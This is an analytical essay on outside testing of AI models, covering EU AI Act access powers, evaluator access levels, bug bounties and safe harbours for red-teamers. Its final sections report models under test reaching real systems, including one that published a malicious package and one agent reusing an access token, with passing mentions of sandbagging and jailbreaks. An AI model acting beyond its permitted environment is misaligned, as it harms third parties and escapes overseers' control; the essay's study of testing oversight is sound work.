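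Article 92 mentions only APIs and other "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. The Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation, and access to everything the company's own employees can reach. It can also set a minimum speed and volume of queries, which would deal with the rate limits that testers complain about.

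The Commission can make the company switch off logging of the Commission's access where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires this. Without those logs, the company can't see the test questions and prepare special answers to them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. This sensible precaution could count against METR and Apollo Research, which both signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 and have more experience of such work than almost anyone. The experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and the regulation gives them no right to publish, so the public may learn only what the Commission releases.

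The Commission can still request access after a model goes on sale. Article 92 sets no limit on when it can do so, and the article is in the Act's chapter on post-market monitoring.

The Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the implementing regulation took effect eight days later. It is unclear whether the Commission had demanded access to any model by December. Neither text requires it to announce a request, so it could have made one without the public knowing. Staffing may limit how often it demands access. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said in 2025 that the AI Office needed many more technical specialists, and recommended 100 staff for its safety unit.

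### What companies promise under the Code

The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Before release, signatories must have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples of adequate access at this stage, including activations, chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, a fifth of that minimum.

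The Code also covers the period after release. Its wording, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, promises "adequate free access" to:

- the most capable version on the market, as far as the risk in question is concerned;
- that version's chain of thought, if available;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and its chain of thought if available.

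"Free" probably means free of charge, because signatories may still choose the evaluators and impose security measures. They may provide access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by letting anyone download the weights. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too.

The Code doesn't specify whether a summary of the chain of thought would be enough. The same passage mentions hidden chains of thought as something companies should monitor because third parties can't see them. This suggests that the promise covers the full reasoning, since evaluators would gain nothing from a summary that is already public.

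The protection for testers is fairly strong. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for testing or publishing, which should rule out lawsuits and suspended accounts. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in rare cases. The OpenAI contract excerpts from 2025 set no deadline.

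But these promises seem to protect only evaluators the company has accepted. The Code requires an "adequate number" of them and leaves the selection criteria to the company. Researchers who test without an invitation would need a broader safe harbour.

| | The Commission under Article 92 | Evaluators under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | The Commission | The company, using criteria it publishes |
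| Models | Any general-purpose model for compliance checks, only those with systemic risk for risk investigations | Models with systemic risk, unless similarly safe |
| Route | Anything from an API to employee-level access | API, on-site access, company hardware or downloadable weights |
| After release | Yes | Yes |
| Publication | Up to the Commission | After a delay of up to 30 business days, with rare exceptions |

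### Three levels of access

The Code repeatedly calls for "appropriate" measures, which its glossary defines as suitable ones that follow best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues tried to make this concrete for outside testing by proposing three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level before it:

| | AL1, "best practice" | AL2, "state of the art" | AL3, "more innovative" |
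|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | API, training checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, sampling controls, log probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt, model's tools, topics in the training data, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Settings used when the model runs, detailed internal test methods | Detailed contents of training data, filter thresholds, full internal test reports, employee access rules |
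| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues argue that AL1 is the minimum under the Code. They reason that signatories must share chains of thought and versions with fewer safeguards after release, and that sharing them before release is about as risky and costly, so signatories probably have to do that too. This is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge other readings of the Code. The "best practice" label also overstates what the industry does, because the 20 days come from the Code and some testers have had less than a week.

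The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for big jumps in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. This makes sense for dangerous capabilities, the paper's subject. It works less well for unapproved changes, because a company might not report an edit to a live system prompt, and if it did, the edit would look like a minor update.

The names of the levels are also not used consistently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but places the system prompt and the raw chain of thought at AL2, so a company that promised "AL1" could mean two quite different things.

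### Has someone altered the chatbot?

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator examined a model in January and still has access in April, when the company's chatbot app starts recommending one bank to people who ask about loans. The evaluator wants to know whether somebody changed the app without approval, and how much they can find out depends on their level of access.

With AL1, the evaluator has January's system prompt and can run loan questions through the API with it, then compare the answers with the app's. If only the app recommends the bank, the cause is probably in the app. But apps and APIs often differ anyway, so the evaluator also needs replies saved from the app in January. The company could hand over April's prompt, which would make an added line about the bank easy to see, but only if the copy matches the prompt that is running.

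AL2 helps the evaluator narrow down the cause. If log probabilities on the API haven't changed since January, the model behind that endpoint probably hasn't either. The evaluator can also check the sampling settings and see how the filters respond to loan questions. These checks can't rule out that the company moved the app to another model.

At AL3, the evaluator can inspect the filters and search the model's activations for a preference for the bank. The employee access rules would show who was allowed to edit the app, but not who edited it.

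None of the three levels includes the deployment log or the approval tickets. An evaluator with the deepest access could therefore find out that someone had inserted a line about the bank, but not whether it was an employee's unauthorised prank or an undisclosed advertising deal that management had signed.

For that last step, the Commission's power under Article 91 to request documents and information is more useful than Article 92. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that companies face fines for not answering or for giving incomplete or misleading answers. Requesting the change log and the matching approvals would probably settle the question faster than months of examining the weights. But the Commission would need a reason connected to the company's duties under the Act, and a recommendation for a bank may not provide one.

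### The security objection

Companies' main argument against deeper access is that testers could steal or leak what they see, or be hacked. Hurel and colleagues examine this argument for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Their taskforce held three workshops in late 2025, and the report reflects discussions with 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in the answer, supported the project. The report leaves out access by regulators, so it applies to evaluators under the Code more than to the Commission.

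They rated each kind of access by how much it contributes to each threat. The table shows the access they rated as high risk, with some of the safeguards they recommend:

| Threat | High-risk access | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Reading the weights | Sealed computing environments, no exports, session logs |
| Rebuilding its abilities elsewhere | Training data | Access only to what the test needs, review of query patterns |
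| Tampering with the model | Changing the weights, including by fine-tuning | None listed separately |
| Jailbreaks | Ordinary queries, changing the weights | Isolated fine-tuning, time limits, agreed disclosure rules |
| Accidental leaks | Reading the weights, training data, test results | Secure handling, staff training, duty to report incidents |
| Stolen logins | Computing infrastructure | Hardware security keys, minimal permissions |
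| Access left open after the test | Changing the weights, connected tools, computing infrastructure | Logins that expire automatically |

Fine-tuning helped most against sandbagging in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, but it changes a model's weights, which Hurel and colleagues consider the most dangerous kind of access overall. Oddly, their list of safeguards has no entry for tampering. Isolated fine-tuning, which they recommend against jailbreaks, should also work against tampering, because a tester who trains a private copy can't affect the one that customers use.

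The public evidence that testers cause such harm is thin. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their real-world examples aren't necessarily about outside evaluation. The closest example is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. That leak justifies keeping weights on the developer's computers, but not preventing testers from querying the model there.

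They also mostly set aside harm that starts with the model's own misbehaviour. Such misbehaviour was part of the problem in July 2026, when models under test at the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular reached real systems on the internet. Permissions and network isolation would do more to prevent a repeat than vetting the testers.

Some safeguards reduce what a test can find. With session logs, a company can identify a thief, but it can also see exactly what the evaluator is asking. A company that wanted to hide a problem could use the logs to answer the evaluator differently from its customers. The Commission can prevent this by using its right to have logging switched off, but then there is no record to help trace a leak. If the company doesn't fully trust an evaluator, a reasonable compromise might be for a third party to hold the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

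The objection is much weaker for the records that would solve the bank case. Hurel and colleagues rate access to system prompts and similar settings as medium risk at most, and their list of access types doesn't include change logs or approval tickets. Such records may be embarrassing or commercially sensitive, but nobody could rebuild a model from them.

### A change made only in the app

An evaluator who relied on the access promised in the Code would probably miss a change made only in a consumer app. The chapter applies to models "and not AI systems", meaning the products built around them. Signatories are supposed to consider the surrounding software when they assess risks, but they only have to give evaluators access to versions of the model. If someone repeated the May 2025 edit to Grok's instructions on X, an evaluator using a private API to test a helpful-only model, with its full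 chain of thought visible, would most likely see normal answers.

Evaluators are entitled only to the most capable version of a model for the risk in question and its counterpart with the fewest safeguards. An app with extra filters is seldom either of these. The glossary says that versions of a model can differ in their tools and safeguards, so on a generous reading, the model in the app, with its own tools and filters, is a separate version, but evaluators would still seldom be entitled to it.

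The subject of the change matters too. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Instructions to push a political claim on millions of users might count as manipulation, but instructions to recommend a bank almost certainly wouldn't.

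An evaluator can still use the app like any other customer, though a company's terms may forbid automated use. It is uncertain whether the ban on retaliation covers evaluators who break those terms. The ban protects them from the consequences of "their testing", which could include testing through the app, but a company could argue that it covers only testing through the access the company granted.

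Under Future of Life Institute's text of the Code, companies that run their own chatbots must monitor the model inside those products. They must also give the AI Office the system prompt in a report before release. The company should therefore have relevant data, and the AI Office should have a prompt to compare with the live product. That comparison may be of limited use, since a company can run several prompts at once, as xAI did. Neither duty gives an outside evaluator a view of the app.

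The European Commission has a better chance of seeing an app's instructions, because its rules cover hosting infrastructure and employee-level access, which could well include the place where a company stores them. A company might object that the instructions belong to the product and that Article 92 covers only the model. The objection has some basis, since Hurel and colleagues note that the Act regulates models and systems through distinct mechanisms. The Commission could answer that it can't assess a model's risks without seeing how the company runs it.

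Even if the Commission won that argument, it would rarely catch a short-lived change in progress. It first has to consult the Board, adopt a decision and give the company time to comply. Grok's July 2025 instructions were live for 16 hours. Inspectors arriving weeks later would depend on the company's logs, unless the Commission had already arranged a continuous feed. The regulation allows for companies to share information in real time through an API, and sending a record of every change to a chatbot's live instructions would take little data.

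## Findings and tests that go outside the agreed scope

A tester whose agreement covers a company's API may also notice a problem while using the company's app as an ordinary customer. People often confuse five separate judgements about such a finding: whether it is valid, how severe it is, whether it earns a reward, whether the tester may publish it, and whether the company may penalise the tester. A tester who reports a valid and severe problem can receive no reward, and can even lose their account.

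### A fault in the app, found by an API tester

Suppose a company has given a researcher written permission to test, through the API, how its model answers medical questions. The researcher asks 40 times about taking two particular painkillers together, and every reply warns of internal bleeding. Out of curiosity, the researcher types the same question into 40 new chats in the app, and 12 of the replies leave out the warning.

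If the combination is dangerous, the finding is valid whether or not the researcher had permission to test it. In a permutation test, a gap this large comes up less than once in 5,000 shuffles, so chance is a poor explanation. Anyone can check the result by repeating the test.

Severity depends on how bad the harm is and how many people it could reach. Internal bleeding is serious, and a popular chatbot probably gets a lot of questions about painkillers. But the researcher used one account and can't tell whether the fault affects all users or only the few in an experiment, while the company has the data to find out.

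The researcher probably won't get a reward. Many companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report faults, but the big AI companies treat wrong answers about medicine as content problems and don't normally pay people to report them.

The right to publish is less clear, because two sets of terms may apply. A contract like OpenAI's, which requires written approval before a tester publishes anything found during the work, could arguably cover the app replies, since the API test prompted the researcher to look. The researcher could argue that any customer might have seen the same replies. That argument is much stronger for the 12 bad replies on their own than for a comparison with the API results, which come from the contracted work.

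The company would struggle to justify penalizing a tester for typing 40 questions into an app, because that is ordinary use. A script that sent 4,000 questions might break the app's terms, and permission to test the API wouldn't excuse that. Under its security bounty rules, OpenAI protects testers from legal action only if they test just the systems it lists.

### What the bounties pay for

OpenAI runs two public bounties. The older one pays for security flaws. It excludes problems with the content of prompts and replies because OpenAI says they aren't discrete bugs that it can fix directly, and testers must report them through a separate form. In March 2026, the company added a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It pays, for example, when text planted by an attacker hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks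 remain out of scope. OpenAI may reward other findings case by case if they show a direct path to user harm and a specific fix. The missing painkiller warning might qualify if someone had switched off a filter, but the researcher can't know whether that happened.

Anthropic's May 2026 policy limits its main bounty to infrastructure and code, and gives a separate email address for reports of jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. It also excludes "compromises involving an insider" from rewards. That clause was probably meant for break-ins with an employee's help, but read literally, it could also exclude a report that an employee had secretly edited a live system prompt, as one did at xAI.

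Google launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are outside the bounty's scope. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google vice presidents Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask users to report content problems with the feedback button inside the product. The button records the model version and the user's context, which Google's staff need to diagnose the problem and outsiders usually can't see. For an app fault like the missing warning, using the button may well be the most useful way for a tester to report it. But Kotsovinos and Flynn don't promise a reply or a reward.

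Microsoft pays for some reports of manipulating a model's behaviour, with awards for "inference manipulation" ranging from nothing to $8,000. Since 2025 it has rated Copilot reports on the same severity scale as its other online services, according to Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025). But it typically pays nothing for reports of inaccurate content, prompt injections that affect only the attacker, or leaks of the system prompt. A tester who extracted Copilot's system prompt and found a suspicious new line would therefore probably not be paid, even though users caught Grok's February 2025 change by reading such a line.

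| Company | What the public bounties cover | Jailbreaks | Other reports outside the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws, hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account bans | Unpaid, except in private programmes | A form for model behaviour, or a case-by-case decision |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | An email address, plus a private programme | Usually no reward, at Anthropic's discretion |
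| Google | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse in AI products | Unpaid | The feedback button for content problems |
| Microsoft | Security flaws and some manipulation of AI products | Typically unpaid if only the attacker's own session is affected | Case-by-case review, with a possible award under a general policy |

None of these programmes' rules include a scale for scoring findings outside their scope. Microsoft comes closest, because such a report "may still qualify" under its Standard Award Policy, but neither a score nor a payment is guaranteed. Programmes usually redirect these reports. Anthropic also closes theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools as "Not Applicable", though it bases that decision on the quality of the evidence.

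### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

In late 2024, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave reasons for not paying bounties for jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who tries it, so its harm to others is hard to assess. Bounties pay the first person to report a bug, but it can be unclear whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same bug. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks. These are good reasons not to pay for each jailbreak separately, but they don't apply to a filter that has failed for everyone.

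Google's staff also struggled to reproduce reports, even with a screen recording. They couldn't tell whether a report was wrong, whether they were testing it wrongly, or whether the fault appeared only once in a hundred tries. At that rate, they would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI avoids this problem by requiring that a hijacking attack work half the time, so that five attempts give a 97% chance of seeing it succeed. But this requirement also excludes attacks that work one time in ten, which could still hurt many people.

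A fault is even harder to reproduce once the company has reversed the change that caused it. Anthropic won't pay for a report it can't reproduce. Under a bounty with that rule, someone who reported Grok's July 2025 behaviour a day after xAI took the bot offline would have had only saved replies to show. The times of those replies would matter, because the company could compare them with its change log.

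OpenAI and Anthropic run private programmes that pay well for one kind of jailbreak, a universal jailbreak that extracts dangerous biological information. Universal jailbreaks work across a wide range of prompts. OpenAI raised its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in 2026. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 and gives testers a free endpoint with the same model and classifiers as its most advanced live model. An attack that works on this endpoint would still need to be checked separately in the app.

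These programmes demand much more secrecy than the public ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* puts every prompt, reply, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's programme need its consent to reveal even a jailbreak it has already fixed. Anthropic's public bounty lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, but the private programme lists no such exception, so a tester whose jailbreak also worked on ChatGPT would apparently need Anthropic's permission to warn OpenAI. There is a strong case for not publishing a working method of getting weapons information, but a much weaker one for withholding it from another company's safety team.

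The public bounties still restrict publication. OpenAI's security programme requires researchers to keep findings confidential until OpenAI authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before publishing and sets no deadline. Google says "we buy bugs, not silence", but requires time to fix a problem before it will pay.

### The OLMo bounty at DEF CON

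Judges in a bounty programme can score reports about a model's behaviour if they have a standard to measure them against. Organisers tried this with OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' side. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

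The judges measured each report against OLMo's model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it performs. They asked whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the card. The organisers had deliberately made the card too ambitious by stating in it that OLMo could handle all common uses of a language model and that a separate filter, WildGuard, would stop harmful ones.

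The judges sent most reports back at the first check. The most common reason was that the participant had given only one example of a known weakness. One bad reply doesn't prove much about a system that answers partly at random, so the judges wanted evidence of a systematic failure. The software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't leave out the attempts in which OLMo had answered well.

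Participants found this standard discouraging, so during the first day the judges added a $50 award for interesting single prompts, alongside the $500 award for systematic flaws. They received so many single-prompt jailbreaks that they stopped paying for them by the end of the day. One security engineer was unhappy when the judges rejected his single prompts, and again when they ended the $50 awards for jailbreaks, but the small awards he had already won kept him going. He eventually won $2,350, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus, which was nearly a third of all the money paid out.

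Another participant noticed that the model card seemed to allow legal advice. The Allen Institute had ruled this out in another document, which participants hadn't seen. OLMo gave legal advice readily and made some of it up, so the judges amended the card to exclude that use. McGregor and colleagues think the change substantially reduces the likelihood of harm by responsible users. That seems optimistic, since the model hadn't changed and few people read a model card before asking a chatbot for legal advice.

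The judges also discovered a fault in the deployment through the reports. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the event's software only prompted OLMo again with extra instructions to refuse. The judges had expected a stricter setting, and the one in use made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see how the organisers had connected the filter, so they could demonstrate its failures but not identify the cause.

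By the OLMo standard, the missing painkiller warning would count as a flaw if the company had claimed that its app warns people about dangerous drug combinations. It wouldn't matter that the researcher's permission covered only the API. But a company can avoid having problems counted as flaws by claiming less. The standard also takes a lot of work to apply. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review, and they relied on legal experts on site and face-to-face help for participants. A product with hundreds of millions of users would need far more reviewers or a stricter first check.

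### Safe harbour for testers

A tester may keep quiet about a fault if reporting it could lead to a lawsuit or a suspended account. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of the leading AI companies prohibited much of the testing that finds safety problems. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had found what he called a plagiarism problem, and he quickly lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

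Nobody knows how common such suspensions are. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers involved. They drew on informal conversations among people who already did this work, and they acknowledge that this leaves out anyone too worried to start.

Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow reasonable disclosure rules. Under the technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. Both would cover any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks, and the company wouldn't be the only judge of good faith. The legal promise would cover civil claims only, because a company can't stop a criminal prosecution.

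Longpre and colleagues argue that protection under such promises would depend on what a tester actually did. The tester would have to obey the law, follow the disclosure rules and be able to justify the work in court afterwards. They are answering the objection that criminals could use the promises as cover, for example by claiming to be doing research when they wanted instructions for a weapon.

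This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court can wait until the facts are known. It is less convincing for suspensions, because a company may need to act while someone is still extracting dangerous material. Longpre and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and give them traceable API keys, or that an independent body could hear appeals against suspensions.

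Vetting protects better against misuse, but it excludes testers without the right connections. An appeal is open to more people, but it may be decided too late for a tester to observe a change that lasts 16 hours. The choice should probably depend on the subject. Vetting makes sense for questions about biological weapons. A fast appeal should be enough for questions about painkillers or political bias, because a tester can do little harm with the answers.

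### What companies have adopted since

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal. Its bounty rules now offer some legal protection for research on model behaviour, although most of that research is outside the scope for rewards. In 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute also listed Cohere as a partial exception because the company allowed adversarial testing of its API, though without an explicit legal promise.

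In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne offered its customers a standard text to adopt. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. This covers much of the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The announcement doesn't mention account suspensions, and the text applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, adopting the text doesn't change a bounty's scope.

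Anthropic runs its bounty on HackerOne, but it is unclear whether the company has adopted this text. Its May 2026 policy has its own safe harbour. Anthropic generally presumes good faith if a researcher follows the guidelines, but it reserves the final decision to its "sole discretion", wording that Longpre and colleagues had criticised two years earlier. The safe harbour covers research on "vulnerabilities", but the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so a person who emails Anthropic a jailbreak, as the policy invites people to do, can't be sure of protection.

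The European Code of Practice forbids retaliation more firmly, but it seems to protect only evaluators whom a company has accepted. The researcher with the painkiller finding would be protected only if the company had accepted the API work under the Code, and even then could still face a dispute over the app.

### An intermediary's own rules

Testers who reach a model through an intermediary also need the intermediary's permission. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* forbids jailbreaking, prompt injection and any other attempt to make a model break its terms of service without prior approval. Applicants must describe the research, the models and hosts, the techniques and the timetable. Approval usually takes five business days and is at OpenRouter's discretion. Customers who test without approval risk losing access to a model, a host or the whole platform.

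OpenRouter has a reason for this rule, since its customers' behaviour could get it into trouble with the companies whose models it sells. It also says approval lets it coordinate with hosts so that they don't flag the account. Most of the statistical tests described earlier should be unaffected, because sending the letter "x" every hour isn't an attack. But the LessWrong user who sent 100 harmful requests to Gemini through OpenRouter, and saw the model become much less willing to help, would seem to need approval. A tester who noticed such a change on a Monday and applied that day might have to wait until the next Monday to investigate it, and the old behaviour could be back by then.

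### When the test itself leaves its scope

In the summer of 2026, several outside tests reached systems that nobody had agreed to test. They included the two that OpenAI described in August, the break-in at a real website during Irregular's test and the unpermitted online activity by agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to a column in SC Media, a security trade publication, Anthropic reviewed over 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three more cases, in which models in third-party test environments had reached real systems. In one, a model solved a hacking exercise by publishing a malicious software package in a public registry, and real computers downloaded and ran it.

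Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all stemmed from the same fault in one test scenario. The incidents that several companies reported therefore count as one failure at a shared supplier.

Irregular was mainly responsible for its error because it had misconfigured its own environment. AISI had chosen to allow internet access, and its mistake was not setting the agents clear limits. OpenAI shares some responsibility for AISI's test because it has a say in whether testers may combine internet access with reduced safeguards.

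Safe harbours offer little protection here. A developer can promise not to sue over tests of its own model, but it can't waive the rights of a third party whose website the model attacked. HackerOne's text commits companies to support researchers against third-party claims, but only for authorised research, and nobody had authorised an attack on that website.

The people who most need a warning may be the least likely to notice anything. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected the activity until they heard about it. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about its incident. It may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened, but a developer could be running the same model elsewhere meanwhile. A short early warning would have taken little effort.

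The tester's other customers need to know too. The SC Media column argues that most contracts require notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own test. It proposes that testers also notify a customer when they find a serious fault in any environment the customer's runs used, even during someone else's test. Irregular's shared fault is a good reason to do this.

To give such notice, the tester has to know which runs used the faulty environment. The column recommends keeping a dated record of every run, with the version of the environment, the network rules, the targets and the safeguards in force. Without these records, a tester might have to search every run. A random sample of 3,000 of Anthropic's 141,000 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the three cases. With records, Anthropic could have searched only the runs that used the faulty scenario.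 The column is one contributor's opinion and gives no costs, but software can save most of these details automatically.

The tester can use the same records to decide which results still stand. A model that should have been offline may score too high if it looked up an answer on the web, or too low if it spent its time attacking the wrong website. The tester should set those runs aside, repeat them in a repaired environment and publish both sets of scores. Results from other environments still stand, but only if the tester can show which runs took place there. AISI's scores need less correction because its test was designed to include internet access, but it should still exclude any run in which an agent got help from something outside the permitted test, such as the access token that GPT-5.6 Sol reused.

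The break-in at the real website is a finding, although no contract required it. It is better evidence of hacking ability than success against a simulated target would be, because nobody had built the site to be hacked. It is much weaker evidence that the model would knowingly attack a real company, since Irregular had told the model that it had no internet access.
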